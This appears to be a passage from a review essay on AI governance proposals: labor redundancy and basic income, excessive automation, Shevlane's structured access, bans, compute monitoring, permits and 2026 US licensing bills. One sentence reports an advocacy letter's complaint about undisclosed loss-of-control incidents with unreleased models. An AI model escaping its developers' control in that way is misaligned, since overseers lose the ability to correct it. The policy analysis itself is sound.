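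To define redundancy precisely, let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be what the economy produces with an amount of labor *ℓ* and a number of machines *m*. A machine costs 1 to use, and a worker's subsistence costs *c*₀. Labor is redundant if, for any amount of labor, there is some number of extra machines Δ*m* such that

*F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) and Δ*m* < *c*₀*ℓ*

The first condition means that the extra machines can fully replace the workers, and the second that they cost less than the workers' subsistence.

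The cost of replacing a worker with a machine might fall to subsistence level fairly soon, even if it starts very high. If it starts at *c*ₘ and halves every two years, it reaches the subsistence cost *c*₀ after 2 log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that a fall from $1 billion to $1,000 would take about 40 years. Starting at $1 million only cuts the wait to 20 years, so the starting price matters much less than the rate of halving. They take that rate from the history of computer chips, and robots may not get cheaper as quickly.

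A common objection from trade theory is that people should always have something to sell to an economy of machines, because a country that is worse than its neighbors at making everything can still gain by specializing in what it is least bad at. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory assumes the workers exist and doesn't usually consider whether their wages cover the cost of keeping them alive. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison with farm horses, whose role tractors first diminished and then eliminated. Labor could be nearly worthless even if it remained essential, for example if the economy only needed somebody to switch the machines on every morning.

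Cheap machines would also make food and housing cheaper, so falling wages might still be enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs therefore say that labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They expect this to happen if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output.

Some jobs, such as priest or judge, might survive because customers want a human to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs". For them to last, customers would have to be able to tell a person from a machine, prefer the person even when the machine does the job better, and have enough income to pay for it. Enough of these jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but Korinek and Juelfs don't think anyone should count on it.

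Korinek and Juelfs base their policy conclusions on how a planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would share out work and income. As machines produce more and labor becomes less valuable, the planner would phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. Welfare systems that make poor people work for their benefits do roughly the opposite. Korinek and Juelfs recommend an unconditional basic income, and taxes on land, pollution and anything else that gains at labor's expense.

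They would introduce the basic income now at a low level and tie it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labor. When they wrote, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue. In response to the worry that people need jobs for their wellbeing, they point out that unemployment makes people miserable but retirement on average makes them happier, so the social setting matters as well as the lack of work.

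### Too much automation

Acemoglu focuses more on preventing bad automation now than on preparing for the end of work. His chapter, which he circulated in 2021 as the working paper *Harms of AI*, covers damage to privacy, competition and democratic debate as well as to jobs. He argues that these harms come from how companies and governments choose to develop and use AI, and aren't inherent in the technology.

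On jobs, Acemoglu argues that companies will automate too much wherever wages are higher than the value of what workers could produce elsewhere. Suppose a company pays a worker $25 an hour, a machine could do the job for $22, and the worker's next best job would produce $18 an hour. The company saves $3 an hour by automating, but society loses $4, because it spends $22 on the machine to free labor worth only $18 elsewhere. Tax systems that favor equipment over employees make the problem worse. Acemoglu concludes that governments should regulate AI and redirect research towards technologies that make workers more productive, and he doubts that more competition between companies would be enough.

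In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) later took a somewhat milder view of inequality, finding that AI is unlikely to increase it as much as earlier automation did because AI affects demographic groups more evenly. He still predicts a wider gap between capital and labor income, and he warns that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may be bad for society.

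Korinek and Juelfs partly agree, since they want policy to steer innovation towards technologies that use labor for as long as wages are an important source of income. They differ from Acemoglu mainly on the goal. Korinek and Juelfs care most about who receives the income from the machines, and think the end of work could be something to celebrate if everybody gets enough. Acemoglu is most concerned with which technologies companies build and whether they give employers and governments more power over workers and citizens, a problem that a basic income wouldn't fix.

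Both approaches have a problem with timing. Korinek and Juelfs rely on a planner who cares about everyone equally, but a real government might not introduce a generous basic income once workers had lost their bargaining power. They estimate that the median American family's wealth covers only about two years of income, so people couldn't wait long for a basic income, which is a good reason to follow their advice and start early. Acemoglu's approach would protect workers' bargaining power in the meantime, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves. If the machine in the example cost $5 an hour instead of $22, automating the job would benefit society by $13 an hour, and there would no longer be an efficiency argument for keeping the worker.

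## What do the chapters propose for governing powerful AI?

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) proposes a measure that AI developers can take themselves, unlike taxes and a basic income, which governments would have to introduce. Under structured access, developers let people use a system without giving them a copy of it. Some laboratories that print DNA to order already work in roughly this way. They give customers the DNA but keep the machine, and they screen each order in case somebody wants to make a bioweapon.

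### Sharing a tool without sharing the file

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", or which models, code and results they should publish. He thinks this question is too narrow. A trained model is information, stored in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool that, on a suitable computer, can finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

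Holding back part of the information works well enough for facts, as when a country discloses how many nuclear warheads it has but keeps other details secret. It works badly for know-how, because the same know-how has both good and bad uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by researchers at Microsoft. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who lacked that code couldn't use the chatbot at all, and people who found a substitute online got the offensive replies along with the harmless ones.

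OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 had a similar flaw. The company at first shared only smaller versions of the model, which it thought would write less convincing fake news, but these were also worse at most other things. Once a developer has published something, it can't take it back if a danger appears later, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

### What the developer controls

Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who may use a system and for what. Developers can build them into the software, for instance by adding a second model that filters the first one's output, or into the access procedure. A company that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses could try to keep medical text out of the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

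Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around these limits by altering the system or building their own version. Shevlane thinks AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to this. Years of work on making a system safe achieve much less if everyone who receives a copy can change it.

Both kinds of control are weaker when the software runs on the user's own computer. Shevlane describes several technical protections, such as designing a model to perform badly if anyone alters it or to require a secret key, but he calls the local approach "an uphill struggle". Some products, such as self-driving cars, have to run their software locally because they can't rely on a constant internet connection. Otherwise he prefers cloud services, where the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can watch how people use it, block those who break the rules,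 and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

His main example is OpenAI's early interface for GPT-3. Approved customers could use the model through a website or connect their own software to it. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), prohibited others (spam), and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts). It also wanted outside developers to keep their products narrow, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable, but an open-ended one would not.

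A developer could make a narrow chatbot by placing a few sample questions and answers before each user's question. One sample would pair a question about a presidential election with a polite refusal, in the hope that GPT-3 would follow the pattern. OpenAI could read these samples and notice if the product became broader than the developer had promised.

The rule against open-ended chatbots didn't last, since OpenAI later released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was still a form of structured access because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. But a developer that can change its rules at any time can loosen them when it sees a better product. Monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because it lets the company see what its customers are doing. Shevlane recognizes this problem and leaves most of it to further research.

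### Does structured access concentrate power?

One objection is that this gives a few companies a great deal of power. They would decide who may use the most capable systems while making money from selling access, and they might not have to justify their decisions to anyone.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent civil society bodies could set the rules instead of developers, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require developers to let outside researchers study their models. For smaller developers and universities that can't afford their own interface, Shevlane suggests a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", where experts would decide who may use each model and how.

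This reply shows only that structured access is compatible with public control. The companies decide the access rules unless and until public control comes. Shevlane claims as another benefit that developers could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. Public control is in some tension with this, because a company can't easily refuse a government that writes its access rules.

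Shevlane also replies that making AI widely available doesn't necessarily spread power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but only the police may use them to make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't simply put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between the freedom to do something and power over what others may do. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how everyone else uses it. If "democratizing" AI means making collective decisions about its use, open release can make that harder.

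The handcuffs example works well for surveillance but less well for a model that can do many kinds of work. A small company with its own copy of the model doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise prices, change the rules or cut it off. In Hohfeld's terms, the company has something like an immunity, or protection from another party's power. Shevlane doesn't discuss this. He is right that open release doesn't make power equal, but it can make users less dependent on a few developers. Whether that is worth the added risk of misuse depends on what the model can do.

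### How the proposal looks in 2026

Much of what Shevlane described is now normal practice for the leading closed models. Companies offer them through controlled interfaces, sometimes only to selected customers at first. In 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before its general release. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the US government had asked for this, and reports that the administration approved a broad launch in July.

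That supports Shevlane's point that governments can take part in decisions about access, but it is a poor example of the "standardized, informed decisions" he hoped for. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes US vetting as voluntary and ad hoc, and the responsible center's $15 million budget as too small for systematic assessment. Some power over access has moved from the company to the White House, but it isn't obvious that users have gained any more influence.

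Outside researchers have come closer to what he wanted. He suggested, among other things, giving trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share information that would help others copy the model. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

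Even narrow categories of withheld information can include most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is close to Shevlane's reason for protecting a model's design.

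Still, METR was free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for mandatory audits and safety standards set by government, and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Structured access does little about those incidents because it governs what customers can do, and the incidents happen before a model reaches customers.

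The proposal's biggest gap is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One developer's controls can't keep a capability scarce if another developer releases a similar model. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

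Moonshot did try one of the controls that Shevlane thought possible for local copies, keeping a model from learning a dangerous skill. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one is still far more capable of hacking. Moonshot can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

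Shevlane was right that local copies are hard to control, and he warned that others would share a system without controls if it was easy to reproduce. But he offers no way to make unwilling developers adopt structured access. For now, structured access mostly restricts the strongest models, and only until an open-weight competitor matches them.

### Bans, computing power and legitimate decisions

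Whittlestone and Clarke also recommend limiting access to powerful capabilities, and they would consider banning a few applications outright. Their clearest candidate for a ban is AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, where it could raise the risk of an accidental launch without enough benefit to justify the risk.

They admit that bans are hard to agree on and to define. The United States had justified its refusal to ban autonomous weapons by saying that China was unlikely to ban them. The European Commission had proposed to prohibit certain "manipulative" AI systems, and they expected regulators to have trouble deciding which systems qualified.

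Governments could instead monitor and regulate access to large amounts of computing power, which would let them see and partly control who can build the most powerful systems. This would fill some of the gaps in structured access because it would also reach developers of open-weight models, at least before they train their next one. Whittlestone and Clarke also propose that governments give free computing power to projects on AI safety and socially useful applications, which universities and companies have too little reason to pursue.

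Whittlestone and Clarke want standards for testing AI systems before sale, particularly where lives are at stake, although they say nobody had a proven method for testing most systems. Such tests would catch a system that misbehaves but not one that works as intended and still makes war more likely, so they would also draw on historical and social research and consult the people affected.

One chapter proposes an early warning system that would track test results along with the money, data and computing power going into AI. According to the chapter, such a system could have given notice of the recent progress in language models.

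People will still disagree about what to do with the information. Someone who cares most about total wellbeing may accept more inequality than someone who puts equality first, and Whittlestone and Clarke don't expect ethicists to settle this disagreement in time. They therefore look for a decision procedure that the losing side can accept as legitimate, one open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. They report that involving the public in climate policy has led to better decisions. Their standard is sensible, and neither an access policy written inside a company nor an informal White House request comes close to meeting it.

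### Who measures AI, and who approves it?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (not the Sam Clarke who also wrote with Whittlestone), argues in his chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), that most governments are losing the ability to understand AI just as companies are deploying it widely. Researchers already use shared tests, such as the image collection ImageNet, to judge progress and informally regulate themselves. Clark wants governments to track AI publications and use the measurements in making policy. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had earlier proposed, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, that governments invest in measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

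Clark saw that tests were becoming outdated faster and faster, and the problem has since grown. His reliance on publications has held up less well. METR found its most informative evidence inside Anthropic, and most of it is still not public, so a government that read only the technical literature would have missed it.

*Legal Elements of an AI Regulatory Permit Program* (Higgins, 2022) proposes a permit program in which officials decide which AI systems may enter the market. A system must meet technical standards, and its owner must show that they can keep the risks acceptable and comply with terms written for that particular permit. Higgins models the program partly on existing American permit schemes and compares it with the European Commission's proposal and with planned rules for medical devices that use AI. He concludes that the means of enforcement could greatly affect how much a program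 reduces risk.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, is similar to Higgins's permits in its main idea. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Higgins's permits would cover AI systems in commerce more generally, not just the most advanced models, and government administrators would be the gatekeepers. The bill relies on independent verification organizations to evaluate the models.

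In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use licensed verifiers. Private verifiers may attract expertise that a government agency can't afford, but a verifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and have models tested before internal use as well as release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, none of which is law, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

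The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). A single continuing violation would therefore cost at most $365 million a year, which a very large developer might be willing to pay. Losing a permit would probably worry it more. But revoking a permit works best when the developer can switch the model off, as it can with a cloud service. Officials would have to get the decision right before an open-weight model is released, because the developer can't switch it off afterward.
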